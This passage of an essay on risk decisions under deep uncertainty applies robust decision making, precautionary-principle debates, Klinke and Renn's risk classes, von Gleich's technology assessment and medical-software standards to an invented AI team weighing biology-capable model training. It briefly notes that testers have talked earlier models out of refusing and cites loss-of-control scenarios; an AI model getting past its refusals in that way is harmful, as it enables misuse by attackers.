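Maximin and minimax regret both rank the options a team already has. Robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 2000s, also helps a team improve its options. The team tests each option against many possible futures, looks for the futures in which it fails, revises the option, and tests it again. The team aims for an option that does acceptably well across the whole range of futures, even if it is the best in none of them.

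Three possible futures illustrate the method for the invented team. In the first, the hazard is absent. In the second, it is real and exclusion works. In the third, it is real and users supply the missing documents. Suppose the team will accept no payoff below −10. Training as planned meets this limit only in the first future. Exclusion meets it in the first two but not in the third, where the payoff is −500. The team could then add a check on biology documents that users upload. If the check brought the payoffs to +6, −6 and −8, the revised option would meet the limit in all three futures. Unlike not training, it would also bring a benefit if the hazard were absent.

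*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to governments. It criticises "predict-then-act" planning, in which officials use risk ranking to decide what to prepare for. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people who spread a virus without symptoms and were ineffective against COVID-19. The UK's national assessment also leaves out risks with an assessed likelihood below one in 100,000 years. Applying that cut-off requires an estimate of likelihood, which nobody can give for a new kind of AI risk.

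In their pilot, they compiled scenarios for biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and concentration of power. Within each class they varied three features, such as whether someone intended the harm, so that the set would cover a wide range of cases instead of the most likely ones. They then rated government capabilities in each scenario and compared the priorities that five decision rules produced. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. When they counted only capabilities that could decisively stop a crisis, containing a deployed AI system ranked first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in 4%.

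If that pattern held up, a government could start work before agreeing on a decision rule, but the pilot is weak evidence for it. The research team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and Mengesha and colleagues describe the ranking as tentative. Counting scenarios also weights each one equally, so whoever writes the scenarios influences the result. Twelve of the 15 planning scenarios that the US emergency agency FEMA once used concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

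Revising an option takes time, and waiting has a value that a simple payoff table omits. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision-maker expects to learn more later, reversible options should be valued more highly. If the team doesn't train this year, it can still train next year, with whatever researchers have learned in the meantime, but it can't take back the model's weights once it publishes them. On this reasoning, the 0 for not training is too low. The same argument can favour acting quickly when delay closes off options. Delaying cuts to greenhouse gas emissions, for example, adds gases that stay in the atmosphere for a century or more.

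### Weak and strong precaution

Governments and lawyers usually discuss these choices in terms of the precautionary principle. It has many versions, and the best-known weak one is in the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. Under this version, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The declaration does not specify which of those measures to take.

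The Wingspread Statement is stronger. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drafted it in 1998. It calls for precautionary measures when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if "some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders have a particular standard of evidence in mind, and the argument is over how high it should be. Critics often take the burden to mean proof of absolute safety, which nobody could provide.

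The burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about a model's risks. A company that may proceed until somebody else demonstrates harm has a reason not to look for it, while one that has to show its model meets a safety standard has a reason to pay for the research.

Under the weak version, the lack of a probability doesn't justify leaving the team's weapon entry at the bottom of the register. The strong version would also require the team to take some measure and produce evidence that the model is safe enough. Neither version specifies whether the team should exclude the data or abandon the model.

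### Does the principle forbid every option?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong version of the principle leads "in no direction at all". Every choice, including doing nothing, carries some risk to health or the environment, so a principle that forbids risky choices forbids all of them. Each of the team's options carries such a risk. Training as planned might help an attacker, excluding the data might slow the search for a vaccine, and not building the model might mean a life-saving drug is never developed.

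Nuclear power is an example. According to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*, operators opened 409 reactors in the 32 years before the Chernobyl accident but only 194 in the three decades after it. Opponents appealed to precaution because of the danger of accidents and the long-term uncertainty about waste. The OECD asks whether, given what scientists now know about climate change, the precautionary choice would have been to support nuclear power.

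Sunstein thinks that people find the precautionary principle helpful only because they overlook some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, they trust nature too much, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. These biases explain much about public debates, but they do not show that the risks on each side are equal. A team can treat a deliberate epidemic as far worse than a delayed drug without making a psychological error. Sunstein accepts that even a low risk of disaster can justify spending money on prevention, and in later work he proposed a precautionary principle for catastrophes.

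A common reply to the charge of paralysis, that the principle should apply only to threats supported by a minimum level of evidence, is not enough. The philosopher Daniel Steel shows in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that if the side effects of a precaution also meet that minimum, the principle both supports and opposes the precaution. He also rejects the suggestion that people should consider only the danger they are trying to prevent. Surgeons prescribe antibiotics as a precaution against infection, but hospitals would be foolish to set their prescribing policy without considering resistant bacteria.

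Steel's own solution is proportionality, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. To apply the precautionary principle, one first specifies a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution. Consistency means that the resulting rule must not also count against the precaution it recommends. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. Steel sets the standard of evidence as low as it can go without making the rule inconsistent, and he does not accept uncertainty as a reason for endless delay.

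The invented team might start with the rule "if anyone can imagine a model contributing to mass death, exclude the data responsible". This fails the consistency test, because someone can also imagine that a model trained on the excluded data would have helped stop a pandemic. The team therefore requires a plausible mechanism with some evidence behind it. If the evidence supports the weapon scenario but not the pandemic scenario, excluding the data passes the test. If it supports both, the team needs another precaution, such as a separate version of the model for vetted vaccine researchers. On efficiency grounds, excluding the data is then better than abandoning the model, as long as exclusion keeps the harm low enough. A remaining harm of −500 would be too great.

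As far as I can tell, this procedure at least partly answers every version of Sunstein's charge. The team still has to compare the evidence for the two scenarios, though, and doing that honestly may be difficult.

### The case against maximin

The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that maximin leads to absurd decisions, such as never crossing a street. In his best-known example, someone in New York must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the plane might crash, maximin requires them to take the dull job, however unlikely a crash is.

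As an objection to using maximin everywhere, this is decisive. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), defends the rule only under four conditions, which he adapts from the philosopher John Rawls:

- nobody knows the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely unreliable;
- the decision-makers care relatively little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
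- the feared outcomes are realistic.

The flight to Chicago fails the first two conditions, since the crash rate of airliners is well known and the traveller cares about the better job. The conditions also explain why maximin went wrong in the team's first table. An outcome of −5 is hardly unacceptable, so maximin gave the team no good reason to reject exclusion. An outcome of −500 plausibly is unacceptable, and the case for not training is then much stronger, provided that the lost benefits matter relatively little, which drug researchers might dispute.

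Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision easy. Almost any sensible rule will favour a precaution that requires little sacrifice and reliably prevents a catastrophe, and the real disputes are about precautions that require large sacrifices and might not work. This is true, but easy decisions are still worth identifying because a team that ranks its risks by score can miss them.

As an alternative to maximin when probabilities are missing, the philosopher Greg Bognar proposes treating the possible states as equally likely and maximising expected value. He argues that this gives the same answers as Gardiner's rule wherever that rule applies. With a 50% chance that the hazard is real, exclusion has an expected value of 1.5 in the team's first table and is the best option. But suppose the team divides the "real" state in two, according to whether a government or a lone attacker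 uses the model. The hazard is then real in two of three equally likely states, and the expected value of exclusion falls to about −0.7. Not training becomes the best option, although the team has learned nothing new about the world. Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for this kind of misplaced confidence, in which people treat an unfamiliar situation as if it were a casino game with known odds.

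### Far-fetched catastrophes

Pascal's mugging is an even bigger problem for maximin than for expected value. If a critic claims that a rival will build a far more dangerous model unless the team trains its own, and scores that outcome at −2000, not training becomes the option with the worst possible result. Maximin doesn't use probabilities, so the team can't dismiss the claim as improbable.

The team can answer that the story is implausible. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that defenders of precaution widely accept a minimum standard of plausibility, under names such as the "anti-paranoia requirement". David Resnik's version of the precautionary principle calls for reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats. For a threat to be plausible, he says, there must be scientific arguments for it, which a team can judge by their coherence, their precision, and whether there are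 precedents or close analogies. He thinks a threat can be plausible even if people are almost certain it will never happen.

The weapon entry meets these criteria well. States have built biological weapons before, and a model with strong biology skills might supply the specialist knowledge an attacker needs to make one. A story in which the refund chatbot starts a nuclear war fares poorly because nobody can describe the steps in between. The team should ask the same kind of questions about the critic's story, including which rival would act, with what model, and why the team's decision would change what that rival does.

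### Severe uncertainty about general-purpose AI

How far these rules apply to AI depends on whether the probabilities of its risks are really unknown. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati argue in *AI-Related Risk and Uncertainty* (2025) that they often are for general-purpose systems. They call this "severe uncertainty", a term that covers roughly the same situations as "deep uncertainty" and "ignorance".

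Zanotti and colleagues argue that hazard, exposure and vulnerability are all hard to estimate for some AI systems. Developers can foresee that someone will trick a model into writing malware, but they have no basis for assigning a probability before the model is in wide use. Exposure is hard to estimate because so many people use free, flexible tools for so many purposes. Vulnerability depends on who is affected and how, so uncertainty about hazard and exposure makes it hard to estimate too. They think estimates may be feasible for other systems, such as rule-based ones in controlled environments, and that intervals or imprecise probabilities can express milder forms of uncertainty.

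Their malware example also shows that severe uncertainty can decrease. Once a model has millions of users, its provider can count attempts to use it for malware. That would not be a suitable way to learn how much a model helps with building a biological weapon. The chapter explains the problem but offers no rule for deciding what to do.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) suggest that when nobody can measure a system directly, the people in charge should base their arguments on theory and the system's structure, and write down what they do not understand and whether it matters. They have applied the method to two cases, including an argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but have not yet tested whether it reveals what real decision-makers understand.

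In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026), the philosopher Tom McClelland raises a harder problem for precaution about AI systems that might be able to suffer. He argues that a precautionary policy has to start at some level of probability, and that nobody can apply it with confidence if the estimates are too vague to show whether a system is above or below that level. Refusing to build any system whose status is uncertain doesn't help, because people also disagree about which systems are uncertain.

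Resnik's distinction between the plausible and the probable is only a partial answer, because someone who dismisses the chatbot war as implausible is surely also judging it to be very unlikely. That judgment is much less demanding than estimating a precise probability, though. In the team's first table, the choice between training as planned and excluding the data depends only on whether the probability is above or below 0.2%. Good evidence for a mechanism may settle that even if it could never produce a reliable figure, but McClelland's objection still holds when the probability is close to 0.2%.

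His own solution is to replace the question with one that research can answer. Nobody knows how to test an AI for consciousness, but researchers may be able to find out whether it has internal states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. If it has none, it cannot suffer, whether or not it is conscious. Similarly, biologists can rule out colour experience in sharks, whose eyes lack the necessary cells, without settling whether sharks are conscious. A development team that can't calculate the chance of a biological attack can still check whether its training data contain the dangerous documents and whether an early version of the model can already help with a difficult step. If either is true, the team can take precautions without estimating how likely an attack is.

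## What does a technology assessment examine in place of a ranking?

The invented team can search its training data for dangerous documents and test whether an early model helps with a difficult step. But someone has to think of these checks first, and the risk register doesn't help with that, because a score of 5 does not show what makes a risk worrying. In a technology assessment, analysts study what a technology could do, to whom, and what the alternatives are. This takes far more work than filling in a matrix, so the team needs a way to choose which risks to assess this way.

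### Which risks should leave the ranking?

In the late 1990s, a council that advises the German government on global environmental change sorted large risks into classes and named them after figures from Greek myth. The sociologist Ortwin Renn, a member of the council, and his associate Andreas Klinke did most of the work. Klinke and Renn (1999), in *Prometheus Unbound*, describe each risk by eight criteria:

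- extent of damage: how much harm the hazard could cause;
- probability: how likely that harm is;
- remaining uncertainty: what the probability estimate leaves out, including plain ignorance;
- spread: how large an area the damage could cover;
- persistence: how long the damage would last;
- irreversibility: whether anyone could restore the earlier state;
- delay: how much time passes between the cause and the damage;
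- potential for conflict: how strongly people would object because the risk violates their interests or values.

A risk matrix records only damage and probability, whereas Klinke and Renn use eight criteria. These allow a huge number of combinations, but many rarely occur, so the two settled on six classes, each with at least one extreme feature. In a 2002 article, they call the strategies for these classes risk-based, precaution-based and discourse-based.

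| Class | Typical features | Example | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | Huge damage, low and fairly well-known probability | Large dams | Risk-based |
| Cyclops | Large damage, unknown probability | Earthquakes | Risk-based |
| Pythia | Unknown damage and unknown probability | Release of some modified plants | Precaution-based |
| Pandora's box | Wide, lasting and irreversible spread, with damage only suspected | Long-lived industrial chemicals | Precaution-based |
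| Cassandra | Large and likely damage after a long delay | Climate change | Discourse-based |
| Medusa | Little damage but great public alarm | Electromagnetic fields | Discourse-based |

Under the risk-based strategy, managers use ordinary risk assessment to make the harm smaller or less likely. Under the precaution-based strategy, they contain the hazard, look for substitutes and set up warning systems without waiting for an estimate. The discourse-based strategy is for conflicts among experts or between experts and the public, which more data alone will not settle.

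Help with a biological weapon looks like a Cyclops because the team can describe the damage but not the probability, so the scheme would put it under the risk-based strategy, along with earthquakes. Geologists can narrow down the probability of an earthquake with more research, but no research at the concept stage would do that for the weapon. If the company published the model's weights, the risk would also resemble Pandora's box, because copies would spread and nobody could recall them. The class of the risk therefore depends partly on the team's own decisions.

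The 2002 article by Klinke and Renn also reports a stricter view, that society should allow only activities that people could manage even in an extreme situation, however unlikely. This rule would prohibit many dams if applied to every activity, so it is more useful for deciding which risks to take out of the ranking. Wrong refund answers can stay in, since the shop could cope with a whole year of them. A deliberate epidemic should be taken out because nobody could be confident of managing one.

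Renn later helped develop a procedure for the European Union that handles the weapon entry better. In *The precautionary principle* (2004), Renn, Stirling and Müller-Herold propose that regulators screen each threat with a series of questions before choosing how to assess it. If the threat is definitely serious, regulators presume that they should prevent it. If it is scientifically uncertain, they drop probabilistic methods and carry out a "precautionary appraisal", in which they compare a full range of alternatives and the proponents must justify going ahead. If it is complex or large but not uncertain, outside specialists do an extended risk assessment. If people disagree about what the facts mean, regulators bring in the affected citizens. Any other threat gets a standard risk assessment.

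Under this procedure, wrong answers to customers stay in the ranking. Biased screening probably goes to a discussion with job applicants and employers, because people can agree on the model's error rates and still disagree about what is fair. The weapon entry goes to precautionary appraisal, because the abilities are new and the data are missing. To sort the register this way, the team only has to judge whether each entry has a usable probability.

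Renn and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this approach, since managers can't work out where to start from uncertainty alone. They suggest that the main interested parties should agree on how much extra safety they are willing to pay for. The parties still need a basis for that agreement, and the properties of the technology are the obvious candidate.

### Assessment before anyone knows the uses

Technology assessment began as advice to parliaments. In the 1960s, members of the US Congress had to vote on projects such as a supersonic airliner, and much of their information came from the agencies and companies that wanted to build them. Congress set up its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and closed it in 1995. The German parliament has had a similar office since 1990, run by an institute of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Eppler and Heil (2025), in *Generative KI für TA*,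 describe the office's horizon scanning, in which analysts search the press, websites and research papers for new developments and interview experts and lay people.

In 1980, David Collingridge explained why such advice is so hard to give at the right time, a problem now called Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they don't know its effects well enough to say what to change. By the time the effects are clear, factories, habits and laws depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He advised preferring technologies that people can still correct after they discover a mistake.

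The dilemma is worse for AI models whose weights have been published, because a company can't withdraw them as quickly as a model that runs on its own servers. Humm and Lingner, in *KI-Systeme* (2021), want assessors of AI to start during research, which they think public debate often neglects. They note that assessors can influence the design most at that stage, but also find its consequences hardest to predict then.

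In prospective technology assessment, analysts therefore begin with the technology under development, because they can already know about it. Once its uses become clearer, they turn to the people and systems it could affect. The engineering professor Arnim von Gleich has developed a method of this kind. *Steps Towards a Precautionary Risk Governance of SPAGE Technologies Including Gene-Drives* (von Gleich, 2020) applies it to gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through wild populations because far more than the usual half of an organism's offspring inherit them. He prefers to speak of hazard and exposure potentials at this early stage, because a risk estimate would require information that nobody can get.

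The method has five steps, listed here in the order an assessment would follow them: characterise the technology, analyse the vulnerability of what it could affect, state the reasons for concern, compare less hazardous alternatives, and choose proportionate measures. The method was not designed for AI. Applying it to the invented team's model illustrates the procedure but provides no evidence that it works for AI.

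### Characterising the technology

The central criterion is depth of intervention, meaning how far a technology alters the basic structures that govern a system. A farmer who keeps seeds from the best plants selects among visible traits. A breeder who irradiates seeds to cause mutations intervenes more deeply, because mutations change the genes that control many of those traits. Atoms and molecules have a similar controlling role in physics and chemistry. According to von Gleich, who introduced the criterion in 1989, deep intervention gives a technology more power (stronger effects) and more range (effects that reach further in space and time).

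Range also increases ignorance. CFCs can have half-lives of up to 400 years, and they spread through the whole atmosphere. A substance like that reaches more organisms and conditions than anyone could study in advance. Those conditions included the stratosphere, where CFCs destroyed ozone. Chemists could have measured how long CFCs last and how far they travel without suspecting any harm to the ozone layer. This kind of ignorance comes from the technology's design, so designers can reduce it, for example by choosing a substance that breaks down within days.

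The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses genetically modified organisms, takes a narrower view. It excludes "unknown unknowns" from its guidance on uncertainty because assessors can neither quantify nor describe them, and leaves decision-makers to deal with them. Although nobody can describe a specific unknown effect, von Gleich is right that assessors can identify the technologies most likely to produce surprises, and a decision-maker would want to know that.

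As an example of characterisation, Frieß, von Gleich and Giese (2019), in *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases*, compared five types of gene drive by their range, how many organisms a release would require, what could make the drive fail, and what could be done if it went wrong. They left out power because it depends on the genes a drive would carry, which nobody had settled on yet.

| Type of drive | How it spreads | Range | Releases needed | Possible remedy |
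|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-shredder | Up to 95% of a carrier's offspring are male | High | Many, for a quick effect | No direct remedy |
| Medea | Offspring without the drive's antidote gene die | High | Many | A second drive |
| CRISPR/Cas9 | The drive copies itself onto the partner chromosome | High | Few | A second drive |
| Underdominance | Offspring die unless they inherit matching antidotes | Low | Many | Release of wild insects |
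| Killer-Rescue | Offspring with the toxin gene die unless they also inherit the antidote | Low | Many | Release of wild insects |

The differences come from the mechanisms. In the computer model, a CRISPR/Cas9 drive converts the partner chromosome 98% of the time. A carrier with one copy therefore passes the drive to about 99% of its offspring (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98), and even a small release can transform a population. In a Killer-Rescue system, the toxin gene soon dies out because it kills its carriers. The antidote then gives no advantage, and if the gene attached to it is a burden, the whole construct disappears. Even without that burden, modified insects would have to make up at least 40% of the population at release to replace the wild ones. A second drive is a poor remedy because it leaves more artificial genes in the population.

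A laboratory that wants to alter an insect population could use this comparison to choose a drive that fades over one that persists, without estimating the probability of ecological damage. However, Frieß and colleagues call the ratings rough and intend them only for comparing these drives with each other, so a drive rated "low" is not necessarily safe.

The invented team has more trouble with depth of intervention. The criterion was meant for technologies that grew out of the experimental natural sciences, and a language model produces text. One analyst could call it deep because knowledge and reasoning govern what people can do in almost every field, and another could call it shallow because it only produces words. Fortunately, von Gleich offers other criteria for people who reject depth, including great power combined with poor reliability, self-propagation, persistence and mobility. These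 suit a model better:

- Power: strong biology skills would help a user to alter genes, so the model could make a deep intervention possible without carrying one out.
- Range: a model on the company's servers reaches only people with an account, while published weights can reach anyone and last indefinitely.
- Intensity, or how much use it takes to produce the effect: one successful attacker among millions of users could be enough.
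- Reliability: the team would be relying on the model to refuse dangerous requests, and testers have repeatedly talked earlier models out of refusing.
- Corrigibility, or how far anyone could undo the damage: the company can withdraw a hosted model, but not the instructions it has already given to an attacker.

### Analysing vulnerability

The assessors next look at the people and systems the technology could affect. For this step, von Gleich distinguishes an event-related analysis from a structural one.

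In the event-related analysis, assessors study who is exposed to a particular disturbance, how sensitive they are, and how well they can adapt. For the weapon entry, the disturbance might be the deliberate release of a virus at an airport. Exposure depends on how many people pass through and where they fly next. Sensitivity depends on how many of them have some immunity. The ability to adapt depends on how quickly hospitals would notice the outbreak and how soon a vaccine could be ready.

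In the structural analysis, assessors look for weak points without assuming any particular disturbance. Engineers do something similar when they examine how the failure of each part would affect a machine, as do regulators when they stress-test banks. Some weak points are tensions that have built up over time, such as dead wood in a forest that has not burned for decades. Others result from making a system more efficient. Humm and Lingner mention factories that keep hardly any stock and depend on just-in-time deliveries, an arrangement that broke down during the COVID-19 pandemic.

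A structural analysis does not depend on a scenario, so its results can help against attacks nobody has imagined. Spare hospital beds are useful whether a virus came from a laboratory, a market or a terrorist. But an AI company cannot add hospital beds and knows little about public health, so the team would need outside experts for this step. The analysis also takes much longer than characterising the technology, which von Gleich describes as comparatively simple and cheap.

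### Stating the reasons for concern

A reason for concern is a checkable sign of severe, far-reaching or irreversible harm that justifies precaution without an estimate of its probability. "Nobody knows what this model might do" does not qualify, because people could say the same of any new product. Von Gleich accepts that prediction has limits but still requires positive evidence, such as a substance that does not break down or an ecosystem close to a tipping point. He thinks EFSA misunderstands precaution when it treats the level of uncertainty as the trigger. In his view, the size of the possible harm is the trigger, and people have to act under uncertainty.

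His model is REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, a substance can count as "of very high concern" because it causes cancer. It can also qualify because it is very persistent and builds up strongly in living things, even if nobody has a theory of how it would do harm. Once such a substance is on the authorisation list, companies need permission to use it, and those that get permission must keep looking for substitutes and monitor what happens to the substance in the environment.

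Von Gleich most wants to copy the direct link between a finding and its consequence. He complains that applicants for approval of a modified organism have to describe its ability to persist and spread, but that it is unclear what follows from their answers. An AI team can likewise write "could assist with pathogen design" in a report and carry on as before. To prevent this, the team should decide before testing what it will do if a concern proves justified.

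### From concerns to conditions

Reasons for concern are only one of the four prerequisites for precaution that von Gleich draws from the European debate:

- a lack of knowledge, ranging from uncertainty to ignorance;
- comprehensible reasons for concern;
- a rough comparison of costs and benefits, including the cost of doing nothing;
- suitable and proportionate measures.

The rough comparison takes account of whether people have alternatives, so a medical use with few alternatives gets more weight than a use in food production with many. Among the invented team's customers, drug researchers may have no good substitute for a model with strong biology skills, but a shop's refund chatbot doesn't need virology. The team therefore has little reason to put the same skills in both products.

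When assessors compare alternatives, they look for a different design before they look for ways to contain the original. For example, a laboratory could develop a gene drive that dies out after a few generations instead of keeping a persistent one in sealed cages. Changing the design is usually safer because it doesn't depend on containment, which can fail. Proportionate measures range from labels and codes of conduct, through containment and substitution, to a moratorium.

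The invented team's assessment might produce the following table:

| Concern | Evidence at the concept stage | Design alternative | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model could explain expert steps in making a pathogen | Strong biology skills are a design goal, and the planned data cover such steps | Leave out the most dangerous documents, and build a separate model for vetted drug researchers | Small trial models show that leaving the documents out removes most of the help |
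| Nobody could recall the model | The company is considering publishing the weights | Keep the model on the company's servers | No publication while any serious concern about biology remains |
| Refusals could fail | Testers have got past the refusals of earlier models | Remove the ability instead of relying on refusals | The model stays within agreed limits in tests with its refusals switched off |
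| An outbreak could outrun the response | Vaccines take months, and hospitals have few spare beds | None within the model | Health authorities see the test results before release |

The team can act on the table even though it contains no score. If the trial models show that leaving the documents out makes little difference, the team has failed a condition it set itself and must choose another design or stop. The trial would also provide evidence about the harm that remains after exclusion, which the team had to assume in its payoff table.

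The assessment can also remove items from the list. If the planned data turn out to contain only school textbooks, and the trial model answers biology questions no better than a good pupil, then there is no evidence for the concern about expert help. The team could drop that concern, record why, and return to it if the plans change.

### Technology assessments of AI so far

Humm and Lingner introduce a set of technology assessments of AI from 2021. They examine uses such as medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and share trading, and find that the benefit and the danger often have the same source. If a diagnostic system works well for years, doctors may come to trust it blindly and lose the skill needed to notice its mistakes. Self-driving cars might have fewer accidents than human drivers, but an attacker could disable a whole fleet at once. A team could look for structural weak points like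 these in its own product.

Their forecast has held up poorly. They wrote that every AI application to date was made for special tasks, and that "strong AI", which could develop itself further, was out of reach, if it was possible at all. General-purpose chatbots were in wide use little more than a year later. An assessment that leaves out a danger because the ability seems far off has the same weakness as forecasts of slow AI progress. Characterising the technology gives partial protection, because assessors can record the abilities developers are aiming for even if they doubt the developers will succeed.

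Eppler and Heil, at the KIT institute, studied generative AI to find out how far technology assessors could rely on it in their work. They traced its problems to structural causes, which they expected to persist as models improved. Much of the training data, for example, comes from the internet, and nobody can check so much text for accuracy. Models also pick up on features that people would ignore, such as a watermark on a picture, so they make mistakes that people do not expect. Eppler and Heil advised using generative AI for ideas and support, and checking everything it produces.

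Eppler and Heil point out that fine-tuning, the extra training developers use to correct a finished model, can make a model forget things it had learned and can also let harmful content back in. For the weapon entry, this means that a team takes a chance if it plans to train a dangerous ability first and correct it afterwards. But Eppler and Heil also listed poor reasoning as a structural problem in the same year that AI achieved gold-medal scores in mathematics. Some weaknesses that look structural turn out to be temporary, so a team should not count on one to keep a model harmless.

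Neither work examines extreme harms such as a biological attack, so neither shows how well technology assessment would handle the hazards where it is most needed.

### How far can a team trust the method?

Different analysts may reach different results from the same evidence. In the comparison of gene drives, Medea got a high rating for range because it might invade other populations. But Frieß and colleagues also report that five of eight strains of the cherry fruit fly already had some resistance to it, and that a Medea drive with a heavy burden would fade without further releases. Another analyst could have rated its range as low. Depth of intervention is an even vaguer criterion. It also does not show whether a technology is worth having, because it is a source of large benefits as well as hazards, as von Gleich and Schröder (2020) point out in *Gene Drives at Tipping Points*.

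Risk ranking also relies on judgement, but a score of 5 reveals much less of that judgement. A reader of the Medea assessment can find the evidence about resistance and dispute the rating. Many of the relevant properties can also be measured, as persistence is under REACH. For an AI model, the team can record whether the weights are public, which documents are in the training data, and how often testers get past its refusals. This doesn't remove the bias of a company assessing its own product. Parliamentary offices avoid that conflict of interest because they don't work for the developer. The invented team could reduce the bias by having outsiders write the conditions, or at least approve them.

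The best evidence on whether the method predicts anything comes from chemicals, where Renn and colleagues tested two screening filters. One combines how long a substance lasts with how far it travels, and the other combines how long it lasts with how readily it dissolves in fat. Each property is rated low, medium or high, and a substance fails a filter if it rates high on one property and at least medium on the other. In the first filter, a substance rates high for duration if it lasts more than 50 days and high for travel if it goes more than 8,600 kilometres.

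They ran the filters on 35 organic chemicals that American industry produces in large volumes and on 44 that international agreements had singled out as dangerous to the environment. All 44 failed and none of the 35 did, although five of the 35 needed a closer look. Without using probabilities, the filters identified in one step the dangerous chemicals that governments had taken decades to identify.

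However, the researchers had used the same 79 chemicals to set the limits. With eight limits to adjust, a perfect separation is weaker evidence than it seems. A proper test would apply fixed limits to other chemicals whose effects are already known. No such test was possible for gene drives, because nobody had released one when the assessments appeared. People chose CFCs as an example after they knew about the ozone hole, so the case, though persuasive, doesn't show how many harmless substances would have raised the same alarm.

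von Gleich and Schröder reply that the method is not meant to predict every harmful effect. They expect people to manage most of them by trial and error, as they do now. The purpose is to find the few technologies for which trial and error would fail, because an error would spread too far or nobody could reverse it. That is a more modest aim, but it can still go wrong in two ways, by missing a dangerous technology or by holding up a harmless one. Nobody has measured how often either happens with AI. Developers could begin to find out if they wrote down their concerns at the concept stage and compared them with what the finished models could do.

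The assessment may also come too late to matter. Von Gleich criticizes REACH for this, since the search for substitutes begins only when a company already has a product to sell. The problem is worse for AI, because a full study of public health could take longer than training the model. By the time the study appeared, the company would have customers and be developing the next model.

The team can avoid most of this delay by not waiting for the full study. It already knows the planned model's purpose, data and form of release, so it could characterise the model in a few days, before buying any computing time. Renn and colleagues imagine a chemist running a new compound through the filters while it exists only on paper. The team can then do the vulnerability analysis while it prepares the data, as long as it doesn't start the large training run until it has the results that could stop the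 run. The method does not force a company to wait, though. If managers have already promised customers a release date, the team may find every concern on the list and still have no power to change the design.

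## What do hazardous industries do when software failure has no usable probability?

Rules for medical devices, weapons and aircraft give managers less freedom to postpone safety work. In these industries, the severity of a possible failure largely decides how much work a company must do on its software, even if nobody can say how likely the failure is.

### Why past failures give no rate

Mechanical parts wear out, so if a thousand pumps run for a year and ten bearings break, an engineer has a failure rate to use for the next thousand pumps. Software doesn't wear out. An ordinary program that mishandles a certain input will mishandle it every time, and it will handle other inputs correctly however long it runs. Its failure rate depends on how often the bad input turns up, which can change completely when the program moves to a new setting.

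The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, is the standard example. Its navigation software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, so one number became too large for the space the programmers had set aside for it. The main and backup computers ran the same program, so both failed within a tenth of a second of each other, and the rocket broke up.

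The US Department of Defense's safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), does not allow engineers to assess software by severity and probability alone. It describes the probability that a single software function will fail as "difficult at best" to determine and rules out basing it on historical data.

A language model differs slightly because it can answer the same question well one day and badly the next, so a team can measure a failure rate for one kind of request. But the overall rate still depends on which requests people send.

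### Medical devices: assume that the software fails

For harms whose probability nobody can estimate, ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires the manufacturer to list the possible consequences and use the list to evaluate and control the risk. Guidance in the 2007 edition gave software failure, sabotage and poorly understood new hazards as examples, and the invented team's weapon entry has elements of all three.

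IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, was stricter in its 2006 edition. If software could cause a hazard by not behaving as specified, the manufacturer had to assume a 100% probability that it would. IEC/TR 80002-1, a guide to applying ISO 14971 to software, likewise advises manufacturers to judge most software risks on severity alone.

Manufacturers use the assumption to sort software into three classes. In the 2006 edition, class A software could not injure anyone, class B software could cause a minor injury, and class C software could cause death or serious injury. The class determines how much the manufacturer must document and check. The requirements for class C include a detailed design for every unit of the program.

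Estimating risk with a 100% probability of software failure gives absurd results. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, uses the example of a program that displays the wrong medication. Suppose staff miss 10% of such errors, and the wrong drug badly harms 10% of the patients who then get it. If the program always fails, it badly harms 1% of patients (1 × 0.1 × 0.1), which no hospital would accept. The manufacturer would get the same result whether the program was made carefully or carelessly. The Johner Institute thinks well-made, thoroughly tested software should fail in at most one use in 100, which would reduce the share of patients badly harmed to one in 10,000.

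That estimate is a rule of thumb from a firm whose clients benefit from low figures. But the objection to the 100% figure is sound, and using that figure may reflect a misreading of the standard. The Johner Institute quotes Georg Heidenreich, who followed the committee's discussions and says the assumption was meant only for choosing the safety class.

IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) updated the classification to include "a risk-based approach". It states that the 100% assumption applies only to setting the class, and manufacturers can use more realistic probabilities elsewhere. Under the 2006 edition, the only safeguards outside the software that manufacturers could count were hardware ones, and these could lower the class by only one step. Manufacturers can now also count independent software and hospital procedures.

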